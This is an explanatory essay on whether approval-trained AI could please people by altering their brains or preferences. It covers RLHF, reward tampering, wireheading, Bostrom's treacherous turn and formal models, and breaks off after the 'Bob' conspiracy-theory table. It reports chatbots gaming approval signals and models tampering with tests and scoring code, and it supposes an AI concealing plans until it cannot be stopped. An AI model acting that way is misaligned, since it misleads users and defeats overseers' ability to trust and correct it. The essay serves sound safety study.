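# Whether an AI trained to please people could do it by changing their brains or preferences

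## What it means to train an AI to please people, and what reward tampering is

Companies train chatbots partly by having people rate their answers and adjusting the system to produce more of the kind people rate highly. Here, "pleasing AI" means any system whose training signal rises with people's approval, ratings or reported satisfaction. Writers on AI safety have worried for years that such a system might raise its ratings by changing the people who give them instead of serving them better, in the extreme case by acting directly on their brains.

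Meta has tried a fairly pure version of this training on its own assistant. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart emoji to a reply, and do so for about 0.1% of messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on a million exchanges to predict how likely a reply was to earn a heart. They then trained the chatbot to write replies that the classifier scored highly, alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts collected 28% more of them than the baseline, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Its tone became more cheerful, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also said goodbye more often, in some conversations turn after turn. Users tend to leave a heart as they close a conversation, so messages containing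 "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one, and the share of replies with that word rose from 0.72% to 2.8%.

A heart carries no record of why the user gave it. Suppose an assistant learns from one person's ratings over many months. Those ratings could rise for quite different reasons:

- The assistant helps more. The code runs and the advice works out.
- It flatters. Telling people what they want to hear, at the cost of accuracy or their interests, goes by the name of sycophancy, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists it among the ways in which AI systems can have manipulative effects.
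- The user comes to believe something false, for instance that a wrong answer is right. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, suggest that language models may sound authoritative even when wrong because the tone fools the people who rate them. Meta's classifier was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, so it could have done little to discourage this.
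- The user's mood lifts for reasons that have nothing to do with the answer, and a cheerful person rates generously.
- The user's preferences shift toward whatever the assistant can easily supply. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a version of this as "preference laundering": over a long interaction the system's objectives end up inside the user's wishes, which the system then appears merely to serve.
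- A drug or an electrode changes the user's brain so that nearly anything satisfies.

The developer wanted only better help. A new belief or mood is also, in a trivial sense, a change in the brain, so the last item covers only action on the brain that bypasses everything the person sees, hears or thinks over. A text chatbot controls no electrodes, and that route is for now far more speculative than flattery.

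### Where the person sits in the machinery

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to increase a number called the reward. In a video game, the reward can be the score. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so developers get the reward from people.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the standard method (RLHF), describes three steps. First, the model learns to imitate answers written by people. Then people compare candidate answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to predict which answers people will prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the first model so that the reward model scores its answers highly. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats RLHF as one of several parts of the later training of modern language models, mainly concerned with style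 and preferences that are hard to quantify. The raters are usually annotators who follow written guidelines. For part of the reward, Han and colleagues replaced these annotators with ordinary users, who had no guidelines to follow.

The reward process is everything that turns what happened into a reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) includes in it the program that computes the reward, the sensors or data that feed the program, and any means by which a user can update the program. The paper distinguishes the observed reward, which the system receives, from the intended reward, which would track the task the designers had in mind. When the reward comes from a person's opinion, that person is also part of the reward process.

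How much this matters depends on when people give their ratings. In the final step of ordinary RLHF, a reward model scores the model's replies. The reward model is a frozen summary of past judgements, so a reply gets no extra reward if it would change someone's preferences next month. The past judgements may well include hearts that replies earned by lifting a user's mood, though, and a model can learn to write more replies like those. Training starts to reward lasting changes in people once the developer collects new ratings from the same users and trains again, or trains on rewards that lie further in the future. The optimization horizon is how far ahead those rewards lie. Carroll and colleagues point out that a recommender system cannot get anyone addicted in a single step, but one that optimizes over many steps could do so gradually. Han and colleagues name retention, engagement and trust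 as signals they hope to train on later, and all of these have longer horizons than a heart.

### What it means to be easily taught

A system that learns quickly from approval is attractive because people can correct it by telling it that it did badly. But it learns to do whatever raises approval, and correction and praise are both part of the teacher's feedback, so correction works only while that feedback is sound.

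*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) shows that a little bad feedback can ruin such a learner. A small language model practised shopping in a simulated online store by day and was trained each night to repeat the attempts that a judge had accepted. When the judge knew the true outcome, the model's exam score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week. When the judge saw only the request and the simulated shopper's reaction, the score fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night in three of five runs and never recovered. In each of those three runs, the model had learned from one to three failed attempts for which the shopper had politely thanked it before giving up. In a separate customer-service test, customers could not see whether the job was done. The judge read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts the model learned from were failures that customers had thanked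 it for.

The experiment used very small models and simulated customers, and the model didn't change anyone's mind. The feedback was bad because the customers were polite or didn't know better. The experiment establishes that what a model learns depends on its teacher. A system that alters its own teacher is worse in one respect. A user who discovers that the assistant flattered her can rate it lower the next week, but if she has come to want exactly what it supplies, she has no complaint and her high ratings are sincere.

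### Hacking, tampering and wireheading

Reward hacking, the broadest of the terms in use, means getting reward in any way the designers did not intend. Meta's chatbot was hacking its reward when it kept saying goodbye, even though the classifier was working exactly as designed.

Reward tampering is the narrower case in which a system influences its own reward process, so that the reward no longer tracks the intended task. Everitt and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at the destination, and stops driving. Tampering with the feedback from which the reward is learned is called feedback tampering. Their possible real-world example is social media algorithms, which some have hypothesized influence users' emotions to generate more "likes". If so, and if the intended task was to serve useful content, these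 algorithms already tamper with their reward process.

Wireheading means raising a reward signal by acting on the mechanism that produces it. The word comes from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) describes a simple machine version, in which language models graded their own work and the grade was used as the reward. On a summarization task, one model's reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy was about 0.05. When the same model was trained on an outside score, its reward and accuracy both reached about 0.20.

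*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) clearly distinguishes wireheading from ordinary reward hacking. Metoyer gave simulated agents artificial "needs" and rewarded them for relieving those needs on the way to a goal. An agent that repeatedly drops a key and picks it up again to collect more reward is hacking. An agent that presses a button to reset its needs to zero is wireheading. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the button, but in only 2 of 80 with it. For the layouts checked, Metoyer calculated that the best possible behaviour would press the button once or twice and still reach the goal. The button can therefore prevent agents from learning a task even when a perfect maximizer of the same reward would complete it.

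Authors draw these borders in different places, and some use "wireheading" for nearly all tampering. With an AI trained to please people, it is harder to say where tampering begins. Influencing the rater cannot be enough to count as tampering, because a useful answer also improves the user's mood. For Everitt and colleagues, whether something is tampering depends on the conditions under which the designers expected the actual reward to match the intended one. For human ratings, a natural condition is that the rater keeps judging by the same standards. An electrode in the rater's brain would violate that condition, while flattery is a less clear case.

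### Wireheading a machine, wireheading a person

AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, compares an agent's satisfaction to a counter in its head, and wireheading to something reaching in and turning the counter up. With an AI trained to please people, there are two counters, one for the AI's reward and one for the person's satisfaction, and the AI's counter is set by the person's.

If the assistant overwrites its own stored score, it has wireheaded itself. It becomes useless to the user but leaves her brain unaltered. (AISafety.info notes that this could still be dangerous if a powerful system acted to stop people from switching it off.) If the assistant instead stimulates the user's reward system, it has wireheaded the user, making her more satisfied without changing her circumstances. It has also tampered with its own reward process if its reward is her approval, because she is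 then part of that process, but not if its reward comes from a source she can't affect.

Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, describes an extreme version in which machines could make humanity perfectly happy with the universe as it is and collect their reward for human happiness without doing any of the difficult work. The usual remedy for wireheading, which Africa and Ting recommend, is to put the reward out of the system's reach. This is feasible when the reward is a score in a file, but much harder when it comes from a person, because the assistant has to talk to her to be useful. Kongsilp used a separate frozen model as the judge to keep the reward out of reach, but the judge's evidence still came from what the user said.

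A machine could please someone by changing her satisfaction or her preferences, and either can change without the other. Satisfaction is a feeling or judgement that things are as one wants them, while a preference is what one wants or would choose. If a woman wants to finish her novel, a drug might leave her content with an unwritten chapter even though she would still choose to write it. Months of conversation with the machine might instead lead her to prefer watching serials, without making her any more content. This second case is an induced preference shift, a change in what she wants caused by the system's behaviour. Ratings could go up in either case, but measuring only happiness will miss the preference shift, and measuring only choices may miss the drug's effect.

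### Is it manipulation?

Carroll and colleagues sort the many definitions of manipulation along four axes, and the worry about pleasing AIs does not need all of them.

Training an AI on people's approval pushes it towards changing them only if it has an incentive to influence them, meaning that changing something about a person, such as a belief or a mood, would raise the reward it receives in training. A chatbot might still manipulate people without this incentive, for example by imitating manipulative passages in the text it learned from. Even with the incentive, a system might not learn to change people, because training may be too short for it to discover the behaviour, or it may have too little power over people to gain much by trying.

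Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about machine minds, and they report no agreed way to measure intent. The worry doesn't depend on intent, only on a reliable pattern of behaviour. Training that strengthens whatever tends to precede a good rating can produce replies that lift people's moods without the system planning to do so, just as Meta's chatbot didn't need to understand how farewells work.

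Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it, since influence that a person knows about and agrees to is persuasion. The more recent *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user. But the worry here applies even without secrecy, because someone could know exactly what an implant does, ask for more, and keep giving the machine rewards that no longer track how well it serves her. Experiments on covert persuasion therefore address only part of the problem.

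A machine that changes people to please them is objectionable only if it harms them, and that harm has to be argued for separately. Changing someone's beliefs is not harmful in itself, since a mathematics tutor that never did so would be worthless. Carroll and colleagues discuss testing for harm by whether the person would have been better off overall if the system had not acted. Because people change all the time, this test requires some picture of how she would have changed anyway. They also suggest asking users afterwards whether they approve of the change. That test is weakest when the system changes people to please them, because the altered person's approval is the signal in doubt.

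Four easily confused questions therefore need separate evidence. Does the incentive exist under the training methods that developers use or plan to use? Do systems learn to act on it, or do they find it easier to help or flatter people? Can a machine lastingly change people's satisfaction or preferences? Would that change be bad for them, even if they said it wasn't? In Meta's experiment, a system learned an unintended way to collect approval, but a count of hearts cannot show whether any user's preferences were different a week later.

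## Thought experiments about machines that make people happy, and the objections to them

The worry that a machine might please people by changing them grew out of a 2001 proposal for making AI safe. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for a computer graphics magazine, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard wrote that he expected people to build machines far more intelligent than themselves within about a century. He doubted that rules could control them, because laws are always ambiguous, and he pictured a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes in the laws that governed its behaviour. He proposed instead to choose what such machines would find rewarding.

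Hibbard's design had two stages. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then use that recognizer to reward a more intelligent machine, positively when people are happy and negatively when they are not. RLHF has much the same structure, with a reward model in place of the recognizer. Hibbard also wanted the machine to predict people's future happiness and count the prediction as reward, which would give it a very long optimization horizon. He himself warned that a machine that maximized average happiness might gain from the deaths of unhappy people. He recommended modeling the machine on the love of a mother, who values each child separately.

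Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, which worked on the safety of advanced AI, argued with Hibbard about this for years on the SL4 mailing list. In December 2002 Yudkowsky (2002) asked what would happen if happiness turned out not to be what people really wanted, and how the design would recover from a philosophical mistake by its programmers.

### The drug

By May 2003 Hibbard and Yudkowsky were arguing about regulation, and Yudkowsky had challenged anyone to name one enforceable rule that would help. Hibbard (2003) offered a draft on 29 May. It would require any learning machine above a certain computing power (he guessed 10^15 operations per second) to have human happiness as its only initial source of reward. A recognizer trained by experts in human behaviour would measure that happiness.

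Yudkowsky answered the same day that "euphoride", a hypothetical euphoria drug, would satisfy this goal, as would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He added that the machine would appear to work as long as it lacked the power to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the resulting fight.

Hibbard (2003) replied the next morning that a machine like this would not be intelligent. He took intelligence to mean having a model of the world good enough to predict the long-term effects of behaviour. Such a model would connect human happiness with family life, food, shelter, freedom and friends, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. He gave the example that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but his own model of the world never led him to think of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

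Hibbard's answer confuses predicting an outcome with valuing it. A machine with a good model of the world can predict what will happen if it gives someone a drug, but its reward process determines how much it values that outcome. Addicts often end up looking and sounding miserable, so a machine that took its reward from faces and voices, and planned years ahead, would have reason to keep people off heroin. But Yudkowsky's drug is hypothetical, and we can suppose that people who take it keep looking and sounding happy. A better model would then only make the machine more certain that the drug will work. Hibbard's own example also counts against him, because if he would turn down a perfect recording of his wife's happy voice, the sound can't be all that he values.

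Hibbard (2006) gave a better answer three years later. Robin Lee Powell, another member of the list, objected that the machine would find people's pleasure centers and leave them on. Hibbard said that he meant long-term life satisfaction, not immediate pleasure. Powell suggested that the machine could lock the "satisfaction centers" on instead. Hibbard replied that most people would not recognize the result as satisfaction with life. He said that they look for someone who is active, has love and meaningful work, and enjoys curious conversation, and that the machine would learn to look for the same things.

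Under that reply, the machine would instead score a person's whole way of living as other people see it, so a woman lying in bed with an electrode in her brain would score badly however blissful she felt. But Hibbard also wanted the machine to keep relearning from people what happiness looks like, because people would change over time. A machine whose standard comes from people's current opinions can raise its score by changing those opinions, which is feedback tampering. A fixed recognizer would prevent this, but people couldn't correct its errors.

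### Smiles and what they are evidence of

In a book chapter that he circulated in draft in 2006, Yudkowsky replaced the mannequins with molecular smiley faces and asked whether Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with them. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the scenario contradictory because the machine would have to be intelligent enough to control a galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human face.

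Yudkowsky (2006) agreed that a superintelligence could tell smiley faces from real smiles. Even a simple program can tell that two images differ by comparing their pixels. Sorting new images into "smile" and "not a smile" as the builders intended is harder, because infinitely many rules fit the same training examples. If the examples show dogs, cats, boats and smiling people, a rule that counts smiley faces as smiles fits them, and so does a rule that doesn't. Greater intelligence doesn't determine which rule the machine learns.

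Hibbard (2006) replied that people agree very widely on classifications, which is how they understand one another. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn this consensus if it were rewarded for classifying things as humans do.

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky then supposed that the machine's concept of a smile matched Hibbard's exactly. While the machine was weak, it could produce smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Once it was powerful, it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. This version is much more relevant to an AI trained to please people than the smiley faces are, because the machine identifies smiles correctly and the failure comes from its builders' mistake of treating smiles as proof that people were doing well.

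Hibbard's position changed over time. In 2004 he proposed two layers, in which the machine would first learn what happiness is from people's agreement, and then be rewarded for everything else it did according to that definition. Yudkowsky answered that the machine could then mass-produce things resembling programmers who say yes. By 2006 Hibbard had given up hard-wired recognition and wrote that he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 column, though he still thought that long-term human happiness should be the basic reward. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, recalled the old proposal while discussing how an AI might corrupt the source of its reward, and warned that AI agents might alter humans to increase their expressions of happiness. One of the book's illustrations shows an AI that earns reward by helping a human, then performs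 brain surgery on the human so that it keeps getting the reward whether or not it helps.

### The programmers, the jars and the sponsor

In a 2011 paper, Yudkowsky considered a natural safeguard: giving the machine a goal that includes its programmers' satisfaction with how it works. He pointed out that a goal of maximizing their satisfaction with the code might be "more maximally fulfilled by rewiring the programmers' brains" than by any change to the code. Such rewiring would corrupt the judgement of the people whose job is to notice faults, whereas the drug corrupted a measure of the public's happiness.

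The AI researcher Richard Loosemore collected several other writers' versions in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) to argue against them. The psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in the *New Yorker* in 2012 that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximize human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Luke Muehlhauser, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, suggested that a superintelligence might find it easier to rewire people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars than to build a world that suits them as they are. Muehlhauser's version is closer to an induced preference shift than Marcus's, because it changes what makes people happy.

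The best-known version appears in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only in roughly the intended way, by answering questions helpfully, having a delightful personality and making money. The more capable it becomes, the more it satisfies the sponsor, until it is intelligent enough to work out that putting electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal "more fully and reliably". It goes ahead if it is already too strong for anyone to stop, and otherwise it may hide the idea until it is.

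Bostrom calls it a "treacherous turn" when an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong. He calls the underlying fault "perverse instantiation", meaning that a machine achieves the goal its makers gave it in a way they did not foresee and would hate.

Rewording the goal does not obviously help. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) published a summary of Bostrom's attempts to do so. If the AI is told to make people smile, it paralyses their faces. If it is told to do this without interfering with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles. If it is told to make people happy, it implants electrodes and keeps them in a permanent "bliss loop". Each rewording rules out the previous bad solution but leaves the AI free to find another. However, these are failures that one author thought up, and they do not show that every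 possible wording fails.

### The argument in premises

None of these authors set the argument out in full. Put together for the case of a pleasing AI, it runs roughly like this:

1. Developers train a machine on some measure of how pleased people are. They use the measure because it usually rises when the machine serves people well.
2. Training gives the machine the goal of raising that measure, or of making people pleased, and it chooses among its options accordingly.
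3. Some way of changing people, such as a drug, an electrode or a slow shift in what they want, would raise the measure further or more reliably than serving them would.
4. The machine becomes able to find that option and carry it out.
5. Nothing else in the machine, such as another goal or a duty to check with its programmers, weighs enough to rule the option out.

If all five premises hold, the machine changes people instead of serving them. In his replies about addiction and life satisfaction, Hibbard tries to deny premise 3 by arguing that an altered person would score worse than a well-served one. Bostrom's story skips the first two premises because he stipulates the AI's goal.

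The word "reliably" in premise 3 matters a lot. A weak AI that tried to use the electrodes would probably fail, and its makers would shut it down, so serving the sponsor honestly is the better plan even for a machine whose only goal is the sponsor's pleasure. One would therefore expect both a safe machine and Bostrom's machine to behave well in tests. This makes his story hard to refute by watching weak systems, but it also means that the years of good behaviour in the story don't support his conclusion, so one has to judge the premises some other way.

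The premises are stronger than they need to be, because they require that changing people be the best way to raise the machine's reward. A machine that learns by trial and error can get stuck on a way of changing people even if something else would raise its reward more, much as the reset button kept most of Metoyer's simulated agents from learning their task.

### Would a clever machine know better?

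Loosemore thinks the stories are incoherent. In each, an AI is so intelligent that nobody can stop it, yet it concludes that benevolence means forcing people into jars. If a person suggested this, he says, most of us would question that person's sanity.

He then imagines the programmers asking the machine to drop the dopamine plan. They tell it that its reasoning is fallible, which it already knows, and that a design error that makes it act against their intentions is a perfect example of such a fault. The story continues only if the machine replies "I don't care". Loosemore argues that no coherent intelligence could know that its reasoning can go wrong and still treat its own conclusions as beyond question. He calls the assumption that one could the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", and he expects a machine built that way to notice the contradiction and redesign itself.

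The objection still has supporters. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) retells the story of the smiling faces and cites Loosemore, among others, for the point that reducing happiness to a count of smileys shows little intelligence.

*Superintelligence 12*, from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the usual reply that the machine knows what its makers meant, but its goal is to make people smile, not to do what its makers meant. On this view, the machine can say "I don't care" without contradicting itself. If it has a false belief about what the programmers want, their protest is evidence that should change its mind. If it correctly believes that they want one thing but has the goal of bringing about another, their protest gives it no new information. Hibbard's super-intelligent lawyer illustrates this, since a lawyer who exploits a loophole usually understands what the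 legislators intended.

Loosemore's argument about checking is stronger than his argument about sanity. He proposes "checking code", a part of the program that compares what the machine is about to do with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky answered that the machine might rewire the programmers' brains so that they approve. Loosemore asks why the machine would do that before checking whether it is allowed to. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the paper, he says that Yudkowsky has assumed, without saying so, that efficiency outranks every other instruction, and that designers could easily rank it near the bottom.

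Yudkowsky and Loosemore have different designs in mind. Yudkowsky was discussing a machine built to maximize its programmers' satisfaction, and changing the programmers is one way to do that. Loosemore describes a machine that must get permission before it acts. If that rule is binding, the machine must also get permission before rewiring the programmers' brains, and the programmers, whose brains are still intact, would refuse. Yudkowsky's reply therefore works against the first design but not the second.

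The second design works only when the machine changes people in one conspicuous step that it can ask about beforehand, a weakness that neither of them discusses in these texts. An assistant that talks with its programmers every day also changes them a little every day, through what it mentions and how it phrases its questions, and no single remark seems to need permission. After a year, the check may still run perfectly while the people who answer it have different standards. The check is only as reliable as their judgement, so it has to involve someone the machine hasn't influenced, or a record of what the programmers thought earlier.

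An AI trained on ratings is in a worse position than either design, because the raters' judgment already supplies its reward signal. Asking them whether all is well therefore provides no independent check.

Loosemore also argues that the frightening stories assume a machine that reasons by logic from explicit goal statements, and that nobody has built a generally intelligent machine of that kind. He prefers systems in which very many weak constraints settle together, as in neural networks, because no single misworded goal can then dominate. By his count, the only such systems at a human level were the seven billion people alive at the time. Modern language models are neural networks, so they resemble his alternative more than the logical machine. Meta's chatbot was one of them. Its farewells were a trivial failure compared with the jars, but they suggest that this kind of architecture does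 not by itself prevent a system from optimizing a narrow measure.

### Does training on reward make a machine that wants reward?

Premise 2, that a machine trained on people's pleasure ends up with the goal of pleasing them, went largely unexamined in the exchanges about drugs and smiley faces. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, challenged this kind of inference in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. In reinforcement learning, reward is a signal that the training program uses to strengthen whatever computations led to it. A system can be trained this way without representing the reward, let alone wanting it. Turner imagines an AI whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a trash can. The presses strengthen the AI's thoughts about trash. If the AI later finds out about the button, it has no obvious reason to seize control of it, because training never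 strengthened thoughts about buttons.

Yudkowsky had made a related argument to Hibbard back in 2002. A simple reinforcement learner that could edit itself, Yudkowsky wrote, would judge each edit by its current goals. The part of it that responds to reward keeps changing those goals, so by the standard of the current goals that part is a nuisance, and the system would delete it. Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might resemble the brain, makes the same point about people. Someone who loves the moon, and hears that a villain plans to blow it up, would not solve the problem by making himself believe that a paper circle on his ceiling is the moon. He judges that plan by what he values now. (Designers can build this in on purpose, under the name current-reward-function optimization.)

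How reassuring this is depends on what the machine already values. If an assistant has come to value a user finishing her novel, an electrode that leaves her content with an unwritten chapter is like the paper circle, and the assistant has no reason to use it. If it has instead come to value her being pleased, the electrode is a good plan by its present values, whether or not it wants reward. Bostrom's AI is of this second kind, and would implant the electrodes even if it never received another reward. Turner's argument therefore makes it less certain that training on approval produces a machine that cares about approval, but it gives no reassurance about a machine that already does.

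One of the two main replies to Turner is that some designs do choose the actions they predict will bring the most reward. The standard example is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. Hibbard notes that Hutter discussed whether AIXI, or any advanced AI that gets its reward from humans, might manipulate or threaten them. Turner's point about what training strengthens doesn't apply to an agent defined as a reward maximizer.

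The other reply is that a system can learn to exploit its reward without wanting reward. If it happens to find an exploit during training and is rewarded for using it, training reinforces that behavior. Africa and Ting's language models learned to give their own work high grades in this way, which can be explained without supposing that they wanted high grades. Turner's account predicts the same result, since the models could inflate their grades from the start and were rewarded for it.

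But this second reply supports a worry about flattery much better than a worry about electrodes. Chatbots flatter people all the time, so training has plenty of chances to reinforce flattery, but no chatbot has ever been rewarded for putting an electrode in someone's brain. To go from flattery to electrodes, a system would have to learn the general goal of people being pleased, rather than just a set of habits that happened to please them, and then recognize an electrode as a new way to reach that goal. Meta's chatbot, with its repeated farewells, looks more like a bundle of habits than a planner with a goal. Larger systems that plan over long periods might be different, but an argument from definitions can't settle whether they are.

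### What language models add

Language models can discuss what a person means by "happy", which no machine could do when Hibbard, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Loosemore wrote these texts. This matters most for premises 4 and 5, which concern what the machine understands and what would restrain it.

Recent AI systems support Hibbard's side of the argument about understanding. A current model can explain why a galaxy of smiley faces contains no happy people, and it can usually work out what a user wants from a badly worded request. The idea of a powerful machine that takes "make us smile" literally because it doesn't understand what people mean no longer fits the systems people build.

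However, understanding what users want has not produced the restraint that Loosemore expected. METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models had tampered with tests or scoring code to get better scores on programming and research tasks. When METR asked the models about such behaviour, their answers showed that they knew users did not want it. This is a small, real case of the reading group's distinction between knowing what people meant and acting on it. Although it involved test scores rather than anyone's brain, it refutes the general claim that a system that understands an instruction will follow its spirit.

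Models that understand people could also serve as better judges than Hibbard's face recognizer. A developer could ask one whether a person with an electrode in her pleasure center is living well, and the answer would very likely be no. That would strengthen Hibbard's denial of premise 3, because the machine would get a low score for altering her. But the judge's score would still depend on its evidence, as in Kongsilp's customer-service test. If the judge sees only what an altered person says and does, and she sincerely says she is living well, it may give the wrong score even if it understands her perfectly.

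We can learn much less from language models about the physical half of premise 3. Bostrom describes the electrodes as "something assured to delight the sponsor immensely", and Marcus and Muehlhauser likewise assume that a drip or some rewiring would work. But how brains respond determines whether stimulation can keep a person satisfied for years, or whether the effect fades or turns unpleasant. A machine that investigated this might find that serving people well was more reliable.

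## Formal models: when changing the person raises the reward

The stories about drugs and electrodes assume that a machine would gain more reward by changing people than by serving them. Formal models replace that assumption with conditions one can check, such as what the machine can affect, how those effects change its reward, and how many steps count toward the total.

The simplest of these models is a drawing. Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, which break a decision problem into three kinds of node:

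- A decision node (a square) is something the agent chooses, such as which reply to send.
- A utility node (a diamond) is a number the agent tries to make as large as possible, here its reward.
- A chance node (a circle) is anything else that can vary, such as whether the code in the reply works, or the user's mood.

A solid arrow from one node to another means the first can affect the second. A dotted arrow from a node to a decision node means the agent knows that node's value when it chooses. The arrows never form a loop, so a reader can follow them from any choice to everything it might affect.

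An agent has an instrumental goal to bring something about if it can do so and doing so would increase its reward. On the diagram, influencing X can be a means to reward only if X lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward, meaning that the arrows lead from the decision to X and from X to the reward. The weather affects a user's mood and so her ratings, but no arrow runs from a chatbot's reply to the weather. A long reply uses more electricity, but no arrow runs from the electricity to her rating. The chatbot therefore can't have an instrumental goal to change either.

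In a series of posts on causal models of AI, Ward, Everitt and colleagues include a human rater in the diagram. One arrow runs from the AI's behaviour to her preferences, because she has to observe the behaviour before she can evaluate it. Another runs from her preferences to her feedback, which supplies the reward. This gives the path action → person → feedback → reward. The path exists even if the AI sends her one reply and never interacts with her again, and it remains if a second AI advises her on what feedback to give. The first arrow is somewhat doubtful, though, because reading a reply necessarily changes what she knows but may not change what she wants.

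The diagram isn't enough to answer that question. An arrow means only that one thing can depend on another, and a reply about spreadsheet formulas probably doesn't change what a user wants. Everitt and colleagues warn that a diagram can therefore prove that an instrumental goal is absent, but never that one is present. The path through the rater shows only that the structure of the problem doesn't rule out an incentive for chatbots to change people.

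Sometimes the structure of training guarantees that the AI can't raise its reward by changing the person. In the last step of ordinary RLHF, for instance, a frozen reward model scores the AI's outputs, so the person isn't on the causal path from those outputs to the reward.

Another rule covers things that affect the reward only through the agent's own later choices. Suppose an assistant asks a user what she meant, and her answer affects the reward only by changing what the assistant does next. The assistant's only reason to influence her answer is to make it more informative. But a rating counts directly as reward, so a misleadingly high rating is worth as much to the assistant as an equally high honest one.

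### Two kinds of tampering, and where the rater fits

A reward function is a rule that turns information about the world into a number. Everitt and colleagues divide reward tampering into reward function tampering, in which the agent changes the rule, and input tampering, in which the agent corrupts the information that goes into the rule.

They illustrate both with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. The agent can correct it by walking to the user's square, or change its settings directly by stepping on certain other squares. An agent that maximizes the reward it observes will change the settings until rocks and diamonds are both rewarded, and then collect both. In another version, the reward depends on what a camera shows, and the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds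 to the lens. The reward function still rewards only diamonds, but it counts the pictures as real ones.

A human rater both observes what happened and judges it. Suppose she asks an assistant for a program and rates the result. The designers want the assistant to earn a high rating by giving her a program that she can see works. If the assistant instead changes her mood or standards so that she rates a broken program higher than she otherwise would, it has done the human equivalent of reward function tampering. Stimulating her brain with an electrode would be the extreme case. If it convinces her that the broken program works, it has tampered with the input, because she is applying her old standards to false information. When her ratings train a reward model instead of serving as the reward, either kind of tampering corrupts the feedback. Everitt and colleagues class feedback tampering with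 reward function tampering, because the feedback shapes the reward function.

In the grid, the settings squares count as a reward function only because the designers label them that way. Without the label, stepping on them would be an ordinary move. People have no such labels, so a rater's standards are hard to separate from the rest of her. A doctor who explains what a good recovery looks like also changes her patient's standards, and few people would call that tampering.

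An agent can also exploit a faulty reward without tampering with anything. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* models an agent that prefers situations where a sensor error already gives it full reward, although the true reward there is small. Similarly, a chatbot might learn to ask for ratings on Friday evenings, when its user is already cheerful. Its ratings would rise without the chatbot changing the user, so rising approval alone is weak evidence that a system is changing people.

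### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Arrows carry no quantities, so it takes a model with numbers to show that an incentive is present. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, supply one. (Micah Carroll also led the 2023 paper on manipulation.)

They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. At each step the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, a reward function gives a number, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The agent looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. The reward function never changes, which is a poor description of a person over months or years. A dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

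- a set of states of the outside world, S;
- a set of cognitive states the person might be in, Θ, where a cognitive state θ includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates things;
- a set of actions, A;
- a transition function, T, which gives the probabilities of the next outside state and the next cognitive state, given the current ones and the action;
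- a separate reward function, R_θ, for each cognitive state.

The important change is in the transition function, which lets an action alter how the person evaluates things. She can then give the same event different scores depending on her state at the time.

In their main example, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the material makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. The original Bob rates an attempt to influence him at −100 and inaction at +10. As a conspiracy theorist he rates influence at +100 and inaction at −100. (The two figures for inaction come from another example in the appendix, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical.)

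Suppose the system influences him three times in a row. He is still his original self at the first step, so the rewards at the time are −100, +100 and +100. Here are the totals for three steps:

| Whose evaluation | Always influence | Never influence |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | +100 | +30 |
| Bob as he originally was | −300 | +30 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | +300 | −300 |

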